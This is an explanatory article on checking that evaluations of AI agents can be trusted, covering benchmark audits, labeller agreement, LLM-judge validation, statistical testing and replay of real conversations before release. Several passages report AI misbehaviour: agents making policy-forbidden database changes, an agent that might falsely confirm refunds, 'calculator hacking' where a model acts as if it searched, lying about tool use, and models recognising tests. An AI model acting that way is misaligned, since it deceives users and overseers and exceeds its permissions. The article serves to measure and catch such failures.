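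| | SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | Audit of Verified, February 2026 | Audit of SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks reviewed | 1,699 | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per task | 3 | At least 6 | 5 |
| What happened when they disagreed | The most severe label counted | Another team rechecked every flagged problem | Reviewers escalated the task |
| Result | 68.3% discarded | 59.4% flawed | 249 tasks broken |

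To select and prepare the 93 developers for its 2024 campaign, OpenAI first had its own engineers label 50 tasks with high confidence, then used those tasks to test applicants. Those who passed got detailed feedback and time to learn each codebase. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* define four levels of severity for each question and illustrate each level with a real issue. Developers had to explain their two main ratings in at least 100 characters, and could report problems that the questions didn't cover. OpenAI still had to clarify later that they should assume images embedded in an issue would be visible.

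Under a deliberately strict rule, a task stayed in the benchmark only if none of its three reviewers found a severe problem. Suppose the reviewers make mistakes independently. If each objects to 20% of fair tasks, the benchmark loses 49% of its fair tasks (1 − 0.8³). But a real flaw that each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing gets past all three only 6% of the time (0.4³).

But in 2026, OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks that had passed this review. All three developers reviewing each task had rated any problem as minor or absent. The rating scale may be part of the reason. A task could be kept if its tests missed "some unusual solutions", but had to be removed if they missed "some perfectly reasonable solutions". Two experienced engineers can easily disagree about which description fits a patch.

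The wording can't explain every case. In pylint-4551, the tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, and the instructions specifically warned reviewers about that. The three developers must have either missed this or considered it minor.

*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's published labels to calculate how much the developers agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works with any number of labellers, was only about 0.2 for whether the issue was clear and 0.41 for whether the tests were adequate.

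Oliva and colleagues then tried the method themselves. Seven software engineering researchers spent a week studying OpenAI's labels and discussing difficult cases every day. Over the next seven weeks, they labelled 840 tasks from another dataset, with two people labelling each task. The labelling took about 882 hours. Alpha never exceeded 0.67, their minimum for reliable labels. Agreement about the tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and lowest in a week with tasks from a project they didn't know well. They conclude that labelling such tasks on a large scale is impractical without developers who contribute to each project. They built an automated alternative, so they have some interest in this conclusion, but their labels and OpenAI's both support it.

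Recruiting experts was not enough when the labelling criterion was unclear. The developers knew Python, but they also needed a shared idea of what counted as a reasonable solution, and often needed to know the project better.

For the audit of Pro, OpenAI trained the engineers on the kinds of flaw to look for and on edge cases. The engineers judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the automated analysis, because reading it first might have led them to look mainly for evidence that it was right. Even after this training, they agreed with the analysis on the category of flaw in only 74% of cases.

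### Grading without a rubric

OpenAI also used outside experts to grade finished work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on work such as legal documents and sales forecasts, drawn from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, at least one by a model and one by a human professional. They had no fixed checklist but had to justify their choices in detail.

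Every model did each of the 220 tasks in the public set three times, and three people graded each piece of work. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits, and Grok sometimes named itself. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that one expert review costs $86, based on median wages. At that price, a team would pay about $25,800 to have 100 outputs reviewed three times each.

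Graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The 70.8% agreement figure counts opposite preferences as 0 and a tie against a preference as a half. Unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for chance. Two graders who each picked a winner by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, so 70.8% is less impressive than it looks. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings.

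This much disagreement is tolerable when comparing models, because individual differences largely average out over nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. It's a bigger problem for a team that wants to know whether a single output is good enough to send to a customer.

GDPval also doesn't refute Husain and Shankar, because it provided the full context for its tasks and left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. A good accountant can recognise good accounts from any company, but she can't tell whether this shop wants its agent to mention card refunds before store credit.

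### Experts, crowd workers and models

Hiring experts is expensive, so teams may consider online crowd workers or language models instead. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support, using 21 criteria from four rating schemes. The median weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowd workers were less reliable. The model had a slight advantage because the researchers compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less erratic than one expert's.

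Agreement depended more on the criterion than on whether an expert or a model did the labelling. In one scheme, experts agreed well (0.76) on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences and feelings, which usually means asking a question, but poorly (0.29) on whether it communicated an understanding of them. The shop could probably hand over "the agent asked whether the lamp was damaged" much more easily than "the agent understood why she was upset".

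*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found a similar pattern in 14 political science tasks. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per task using the same written rules as 13 language models. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. On both groups of tasks, 165 crowd workers who labelled some of the texts agreed with the researchers less than the models did. The researchers deliberately had no training and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team might well beat the models.

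Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the rules for one task on which they had often disagreed. They gave clearer definitions, said explicitly what to include and exclude, and explained how to handle mixed cases. Alpha among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The humans had seen the texts before, which may have helped, but agreement with most of the recent models rose too. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

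Crowd workers can also do well if a team selects them carefully and combines their answers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) recruited eight German speakers to label hate speech on TikTok, kept the six who qualified, and ran a pilot of 200 items. An expert later relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), rising to 96.3% where the crowd was unanimous. Individual workers agreed with one another much less (0.47), so collecting only one label per item would have produced worse data.

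Annotators can agree very closely when they have a precise rule. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports written by AI agents, ten annotators with PhD-level training decided whether each report stated or clearly paraphrased a particular piece of knowledge fully, partly or not at all. Two people labelled each of 3,695 items, and kappa was 0.84 before a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's developers were also skilled, but they had to answer a much vaguer question.

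### What a hand-over needs

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe successfully handing labelling to outsiders. They needed labels for 2,458 cases, each label recording whether a research report or a coding agent's trace met one criterion. They first removed about 6% of the criteria because nobody could tell from the evidence whether they were met. One required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

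Four professional labelling teams then competed to label the reports, and five competed to label the coding traces. Peng and colleagues chose the most accurate team in each pilot, and both winners scored above 90%. Before the main job, they went through the errors with the winners and clarified the guidelines. An internal group independently labelled every case. The hired and internal labels agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81), and the researchers rechecked the rest.

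The hired labellers, who had passed a competitive test, applied an already clear rule more accurately than the internal group. On the coding traces, they scored 94.8% against the final labels, while the internal group scored 86.2%. Each score averages accuracy on criteria that the agent met and accuracy on criteria that it didn't. The final labels can't reveal errors that both groups made, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that insiders always apply a rule better.

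The whole process took about 500 hours, or roughly $10 per case at the US wage the researchers quote. A product team wouldn't want to label everything twice, since the aim is to save its experts' time. The shop can get by with less, but it needs six things before it hands over the "next step" check in its rubric, which requires the agent to tell the customer what will happen and by when:

- A rubric with borderline examples. In a small experiment for *RubricBench* (2026), even experienced annotators struggled when they had to follow poor criteria written by a model.
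- A set of conversations labelled in-house. The director and the manager label 250 of them separately and settle their differences. They use 20 for training, 200 for two pilots and 30 as hidden checks.
- A pilot with a threshold that the team sets in advance. The shop requires a kappa of at least 0.70 between the outsiders and its own labels. The director and the manager reached only about 0.73 with each other on whole refund traces, so asking for 0.90 would be unrealistic.
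- An "unclear" option. For *BIABench* (2026), an expert judged how well AI agents had analysed biological images, and skipped 15% of the 1,273 rubric items. Without that option, the expert would have had to guess on many of them.
- A route for disputes. Labellers send questions to the director, and every labeller gets the answer.
- Hidden checks. The shop mixes conversations with known answers into the main job, so it can notice if a labeller becomes careless.

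This preparation takes 25 hours of work in total if two people each label the same 250 conversations at three minutes per conversation. If the shop wanted only 200 labels, the director could do them alone in ten hours. Outsiders make sense here because the shop has 1,500 conversations every month.

### A pilot that fails

The shop hires three outside labellers and gives them the rubric and the training examples. They share out the first 100 pilot conversations, with these invented results:

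| First pilot | Outsiders: pass | Outsiders: fail | Outsiders: unclear | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop: pass | 51 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Shop: fail | 17 | 19 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 68 | 24 | 8 | 100 |

Excluding the unclear cases, the outsiders agreed with the shop on 70 of 92 conversations, or 76%. Kappa is 0.47, far below the threshold. The outsiders missed 17 of the 36 failures they gave a verdict on, so their labels would make the agent look much better than it is.

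Before deciding whether to look for better labellers, the director reads the 22 disagreements. In 12 of them, the agent said something like "you'll hear back in a few days". The outsiders passed these replies because they gave a time, but the shop failed them because the customer wouldn't know when to complain. All three labellers made this mistake. The rubric didn't help them, because its examples included a promise with no time and a promise for Thursday, but nothing in between.

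In another four cases, the agent had told the customer when a colleague would decide on the refund, but not when the money would arrive. The outsiders failed these and the shop passed them, since nobody can promise a payment date before the refund is approved. Six of the eight unclear cases were unclear because the customer had left the chat before the agent could explain anything. Only the last six disagreements look like ordinary slips.

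The director therefore changes the rubric:

- The customer must be able to tell on which day the shop is late. "Within two business days" passes and "in a few days" fails.
- If a colleague has to approve the refund, a date for the decision is enough.
- If the customer leaves before the agent can reply, the check doesn't apply.

If the shop had simply replaced the labellers, the next ones would probably have made the same mistakes. The director and the manager also check their own labels for the remaining conversations against the new rules, which may change a few of those labels.

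The outsiders then label the second set of 100, which they haven't seen or discussed:

| Second pilot | Outsiders: pass | Outsiders: fail | Outsiders: unclear | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop: pass | 55 | 3 | 1 | 59 |
| Shop: fail | 5 | 35 | 1 | 41 |
| Total | 60 | 38 | 2 | 100 |

They now agree on 90 of 98 conversations, kappa is 0.83, and they catch 35 of 40 failures. With a sample this size, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.94, and even the low end is above the threshold.

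During the main job, each labeller gets about 500 conversations a month, plus the 30 hidden checks. The shop reviews a labeller's work after six or more mistakes on the hidden checks. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of making that many, while someone who is right only 75% of the time has about an 80% chance. About half of the hidden checks should be failures, because a labeller who passed everything without reading it would do quite well on a set of mostly good conversations. If all three labellers get the same hidden check wrong, the director looks at the rubric again before talking to any of them.

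## How does a team check that its own eval can be trusted?

The outside labellers can check the shop's refund conversations every month, but the shop also wants a result within an hour whenever it edits the agent's instructions or tries a new model. For that it needs tasks it can rerun and automated graders. Even if every task comes from a real customer, the score can mislead the shop. The graders may score conversations differently than the labellers would, a higher score may be due to chance, or a real gain on the eval may not help customers.

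### Code checks and LLM judges

Anthropic's engineers grade with code when possible and use a language model, called an LLM judge, only when necessary. Code is fast, cheap and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a good answer in an unexpected form, like the "96.12" that failed on CORE-Bench. An LLM judge can handle many different wordings, but it costs more, its grades can vary between runs, and it may apply a different standard from the team's.

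The two kinds of grader therefore need different checks. Code that checks whether a refund reached the original card tests the fact directly, so the guide on hamel.dev doesn't require human labels. Each rule needs only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail. For a judge that decides whether the agent gave the customer a clear date, the guide recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples.

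That number applies to each type of failure, because Husain and Shankar advise building a separate judge for each. They say the most common mistake is using one judge to catch too many kinds of error. A narrow judge is easier to align with people's verdicts, and when it fails a conversation, the team knows what to fix. They give each judge only the parts of the trace it needs, since irrelevant text can make its verdicts worse. Anthropic's engineers also give judges an "Unknown" option, like the "unclear" option for outside labellers.

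### Testing a judge against people's labels

The shop builds a judge for the "next step" check in its refund rubric. The director picks 100 passes and 100 failures from the conversations that the outsiders have labelled, and checks each label herself. Following Husain and Shankar's proportions, she divides them into three sets:

- Training (10–20%): 40 conversations that the team may use as examples in the judge's prompt.
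- Development (40–45%): 80 conversations on which the team runs the judge, reads the disagreements and improves the prompt.
- Test (40–45%): 80 conversations that nobody uses until the judge is finished.

The team needs a separate test set because each change it makes in response to the development set fits the judge more closely to those 80 conversations. After many rounds, the judge may do well on them but poorly on new ones, which is called overfitting. If overfitting makes the test result much worse than the development result, the team has to revise the judge and label a new test set.

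Software can rewrite the judge's prompt to improve agreement with the human labels, but Husain and Shankar suggest reading some disagreements first. The judge may lack the part of the conversation where the agent gave the date, or the human label may be wrong, and rewording the prompt wouldn't fix either problem.

On the test set, the shop's judge flags 32 of the 40 failures (80%) and passes 38 of the 40 good conversations (95%). The shop needs both rates because a useless judge can still agree with people most of the time. If 10% of live conversations fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. The shop's judge would agree 93.5% of the time, only slightly more often, even though it catches most failures and the other judge catches none.

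Whether false alarms or missed failures matter more depends on the check. The shop would accept many false alarms from a grader that looks for payments to the wrong person, because reading each alarm takes a minute, while a missed failure costs the shop a refund.

### From flagged conversations to a failure rate

The shop now runs the judge on 1,000 new refund conversations, and it flags 125 of them, or 12.5%. The true failure rate is probably lower. If 100 of the conversations really fail, the judge catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 good ones, or 45, for a total of 125. A flagged rate of 12.5% therefore implies a true failure rate of 10%.

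The general formula comes from a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which researchers also use for medical screening tests:

true failure rate = (flagged − (1 − passed)) / (caught + passed − 1)

Here "flagged" is the share of all conversations that the judge flags, "caught" is the share of failures it catches, and "passed" is the share of good outputs it passes. For the shop:

(0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10

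The judge passes 95% of good conversations, but more than a third of its flags are false alarms because good conversations far outnumber bad ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected LLM judge overstates the failure rate when failures are rare and understates it when they are common. For the shop's judge, false alarms and missed failures cancel out when 20% of conversations fail. If 40% failed, it would flag only 35%.

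The corrected figure is uncertain because the shop has only estimates of the judge's two rates. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend puts the true failure rate between 0% and about 17%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which the shop estimated from two mistakes in 40 good conversations. If the shop labelled another 160 good conversations and found the same false-alarm rate, the interval would shrink to about 5% to 15%. Labelling more failures would help much less, since failures are a small part of the traffic.

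The correction also needs a judge that does clearly better than guessing. A judge that flags 50% of failures and 50% of good outputs makes the correction's denominator zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable as a judge's accuracy approaches guessing. It adds that a team can reuse the same error rates for several models only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them.

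A small difference in the judge's error rates between two versions of an agent can reverse a comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly passes 90% of the old version's good outputs but only 87% of the new version's, and it wrongly passes 5% of the bad outputs from both. The measured pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 points, and adding tasks would make that result more precise without correcting it.

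Husain and Shankar think a team can usually use the same model as agent and judge, provided that its verdicts match people's. But some models favour their own writing. If the shop switches its agent to the model it already uses as a judge, the new version may score higher for that reason alone, so the director should label some outputs from both versions.

### What happens without validation

Many teams use an LLM judge without checking it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much such a judge's grades can differ from other measures of success. Im ran two models on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ2-bench and graded each of the 2,160 resulting conversations in several ways. The benchmark's own grader compares the final database and the agent's actions with a known correct answer. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript without seeing that answer or the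 company's policy, much as a judge in a real product often does.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice, so a team that tested only for consistency would have thought it excellent. But it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of conversations. Almost all the disagreements were conversations that the judge passed and the benchmark failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed.

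To find out which grader was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11. The software had shortened the transcripts it saw, but when Im gave the judge the full versions, it still passed 10.

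Im also tried stronger judges and a simple check that uses no model. For each task, the check compares whether the database changed at all with whether it should have.

| Grader | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Correct conversations wrongly failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 11 | 73.7% |
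| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Simple database check | 11 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Benchmark's own grader | 11 | 9 | 81.8% |

The policy document made the stronger judge much too strict and made no real difference to GPT-4.1 mini. The simple check did well because an unauthorised cancellation is obvious in the database but easy to miss in a polite conversation. However, it missed 25 conversations in which the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. It also had the advantage of taking the expected behavior from the benchmark's answers. The shop can do the same in its eval, where it knows what each task should lead to, but it won't have that information for new customers' requests.

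These results don't rule out LLM judges, because Im's judges gave one verdict on the whole conversation and nobody had adjusted them to match human labels. The two human labellers also struggled to agree on whether the agent had followed the policy, with a kappa of only 0.31 even after they had met to clarify the criterion. A rule that always answers "yes" to that question matched the final labels as well as any of the four main graders did. Both labellers worked at the same organisation and one was Im, so their labels are less independent than outsiders' would be. A team whose own experts disagree this much needs to split "followed the policy" into narrower questions before it builds a judge.

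The study also shows that a grader can make errors when its input leaves out evidence. Im tested safeguards in which a second model had to approve database changes. In one conversation, this model repeatedly rejected a legitimate order change because its input didn't show that the order was still pending. That fact appeared 950 characters into a tool result, and the software passed on only the first 800. Giving a grader less to read helps only if the team checks that the necessary evidence is still there.

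### A judge whose warnings went nowhere

A judge can detect a failure without triggering any action. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent's automatic quality gate, which decides whether a conversation counts as a failure, flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 separate defects.

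The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate, because its programmers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

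No statistical correction can help when the gate isn't connected to the judge, because the gate then flags 0% of conversations whether the true failure rate is 2% or 40%. The shop can test for this kind of fault by putting a few known failures through the whole process, from the trace to the release decision, and checking that they block the release.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose the shop now trusts its graders and its agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. Even with perfect grading, another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The 95% margin of error is:

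1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09

The true pass rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. To halve the margin, the shop would need 400 tasks.

A new version passes 78. If the shop had tested the two versions on different sets of 100 tasks, the margin on the difference would be about 12 points, so the eight-point gain could easily be luck. But it used the same tasks for both, with these invented results:

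| | New version: pass | New version: fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version: pass | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Old version: fail | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

On 88 tasks, the versions got the same result. Some tasks are easy and some are hard for any version, and this variation cancels out when the shop compares the versions task by task. In mathematical terms:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

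The more often A and B succeed and fail on the same tasks, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. Here the margin of error falls to about 7 points, so the gain is probably real. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison in general because it requires nothing extra.

For pass/fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. On a 100-task eval, for example, a new version might pass 10 tasks that the old one fails and fail 2 that the old one passes, a gain of eight points. If neither version were better, each of those 12 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. With a split of 22 to 14, the gain would still be eight points but could easily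 be due to chance.

Running each task several times helps less than adding tasks. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for evals, explains that treating repeated answers to the same question as independent makes the margin of error look too small. Suppose the shop runs its 100 tasks five times each. If the agent has a 70% chance of passing each task, the 500 trials give a margin of 4 points. If it always passes 70 tasks and always fails the other 30, the margin stays at 9 points because the repeats add no information. Most agents fall between these cases, so the library calculates the margin by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's trials together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

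A team should work out how many tasks it needs before running the eval. If one version of an agent passes and the other fails on 12% of tasks, the team needs about 145 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of eight percentage points in success rate. For a gain of two points, it needs about 2,350. A small team can't realistically measure gains that small, so it should choose between similar versions based on price, speed or how serious their failures are.

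Trying many versions also raises the chance of a false result. If the shop tests 20 new prompts that are no better or worse than the old one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). The shop can use a stricter threshold when it makes many comparisons, as *evalci* does, or test the apparent winner again on new tasks.

A team whose tasks are expensive to run may want to run only some of them. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a subset without running the agent first. One example used 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen to cover different projects, lengths and kinds of issue. The agent's success rate on these was within 0.8 points of its rate on all 500, and the cost fell from $225 to $47. The paper chose this example to show the possible saving,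 so the error will often be larger. The 0.8 points is also only the error relative to the full benchmark, whose 500 tasks are themselves a sample of possible requests.

To find failures quickly, the team should test the agent on the tasks that look hardest. When Asgari and colleagues had a language model pick such tasks, 53.0% of them revealed a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. The shop could use this method after every small change to the agent, but it shouldn't report the pass rate on those tasks as the agent's overall success rate.

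### Do gains on the eval reach users?

An accurate grader and enough tasks can show that a new version of the agent does better on the eval, but not that it helps users more. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that agreement with human labels can't show whether users benefit. The team needs to know whether past changes that raised the eval score also improved results for users.

Schultzberg tried this on 183 experiments in which the news site Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Differences in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effect on clicks, even after a correction for measurement noise. This is partly because a vague headline can attract more readers than a clear one. A rubric about curiosity might have done better. A product team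 can easily make the same mistake of rating the wrong quality, for instance by rewarding thorough answers when its customers want short ones.

Other evals have predicted live results better. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's overall ratings of proposed strategies and the results of A/B tests. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes five deployed support agents whose developers used evals to improve them. Customer satisfaction rose for all five, which shows that developing agents with evals can work, but not that each gain in the eval raised satisfaction. Cursor also checks CursorBench against live experiments.

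The shop can collect its own evidence by recording how much the eval score and the live result each moved for every change it tests on customers. It needs many such pairs. Measurement noise can also make a real relationship look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the eval actually explains 60% of the variation in live results, but the figure calculated from the noisy records is only 24%.

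If the shop comes to trust the eval enough to release high-scoring changes without an A/B test, it stops collecting evidence about how those changes perform with users. The eval could then stop predicting live results without anyone noticing. Schultzberg therefore recommends continuing to test a random share of the high-scoring changes on users.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a method for testing an unreleased model on real requests without exposing users to it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, presents the method as an addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. The full paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, describes five steps:

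1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of bad behavior.
4. Use fixed graders to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

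The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, covering 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as lying about the use of a tool. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which covers only prohibited content. In 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the difficult prompts in seven.

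Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But because some behaviors are far more common than others, the correlation can be this high even when individual forecasts are several times too high or too low.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well overall as replay. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors. Developers most want to know about large changes, and replay was closer for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

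The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers found their largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live product, rather than from changes in what users asked.

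Replay is harder when an agent uses tools, because an unreleased agent can't safely act on live systems. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on OpenAI employees' coding sessions by having another model try to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could use the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access.

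Replayed conversations also give a model less reason to guess at a test's purpose, which the agents in Hsu and Arnesen's study did. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

The shop could replay last month's refund conversations with a new model and a copy of its order system. The shop can judge only the new model's next reply, because the customer's message after that was a response to the old agent. If the shop replays 1,500 conversations and finds no payment to the wrong card, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. OpenAI's researchers note that a test of a million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. Last month's customers may also differ from next month's, for example if the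 shop starts selling sofas.

If the agent stores memories about customers, the replay has to include them. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) shows that the same model can answer the same question differently in a logged-in, personalised session.

### What live evidence misses

An eval and a replay both stop short of the customer's reaction. Several methods measure it, each with gaps:

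| Method | What the shop can learn | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A/B test | Whether customers do better with the new version | The reason, and any version the shop doesn't release |
| User feedback | Problems that nobody thought to test | Failures that customers don't notice or report |
| Monitoring of live traces | How often known failures happen | Failures that the graders can't recognise |
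| Product metrics | Whether customers return and keep buying | How much of the change is due to the agent |

A/B tests give the most direct evidence, but they need a lot of traffic. Suppose the old agent settles 70% of refunds without the customer having to come back, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 73%. It would need about 3,550 refunds for each version, which would take almost five months at 1,500 refunds a month.

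The shop also has to choose carefully which outcome to measure. If it counts every conversation handled without a human colleague as a success, an agent that falsely confirms refunds will look better than an honest one. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, a problem counts as resolved only if no human colleague was needed and the customer doesn't make contact again within seven days.

For monitoring, Husain and Shankar suggest running judges on a sample of live conversations and calculating a confidence interval for the result. When monitoring reveals a new failure, the shop adds examples of it to its regression eval.

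Product metrics are useful for long-term trends, but they respond more slowly still, and prices, delivery times and the season affect them too.

### How evals go out of date

As an agent improves, its eval becomes less informative. Anthropic's engineers call an eval saturated when the agent passes every solvable task. Even before then, large improvements start to look small. An agent that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its failure rate, but on 100 tasks it passes only two more.

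An eval can also be too easy in one respect without the team realising. Qodo, for example, missed Claude Opus 4.5's gains on longer tasks because it used one-shot evals. If a new model scores no better than the old one, the team should check whether its tasks could show an improvement before deciding that an upgrade isn't worth the money.

Husain and Shankar would try to make a saturated eval harder before running it less often or retiring it. They also consider how much damage a failure would do. If an expensive judge checks whether a legal assistant leaks confidential information, they would run it before every release, even if the assistant always passes. They would only occasionally run an expensive check on a minor formatting preference, or drop it.

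Tasks and labels also become outdated when the business changes. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 45 days, the old eval will fail an agent that correctly refunds an unused lamp on day 34. The shop has to update the tasks, the agent's instructions and the rubric. It also has to update the labelled conversations it uses to test its judges, or a judge that applies the new policy correctly will appear to make mistakes.

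Keeping an eval private prevents other companies' models from learning the answers, but the team can still tune its own agent too closely to the tasks. The shop might rewrite the agent's instructions 30 times and keep whichever version passes the most of the same 100 tasks. Some of the changes will help only with those customers' wording. This overfitting can also affect a judge, and the remedy is similar. The shop keeps a second set of 100 tasks that it doesn't look at while making changes. If the score rises from 70% to 90% on the first set but only from 70% to 74% on the second, most of the improvement won't carry over to new customers. Once the shop starts using the second set to choose between versions, it needs new tasks from recent conversations.

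Someone has to be responsible for this work. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the software that runs the evals, and engineers don't trust a score until someone has read some of the traces. If the shop's score jumps from 70% to 95% overnight, the agent may have improved, or a grader may have started passing empty replies. Reading ten traces will usually show which one happened.
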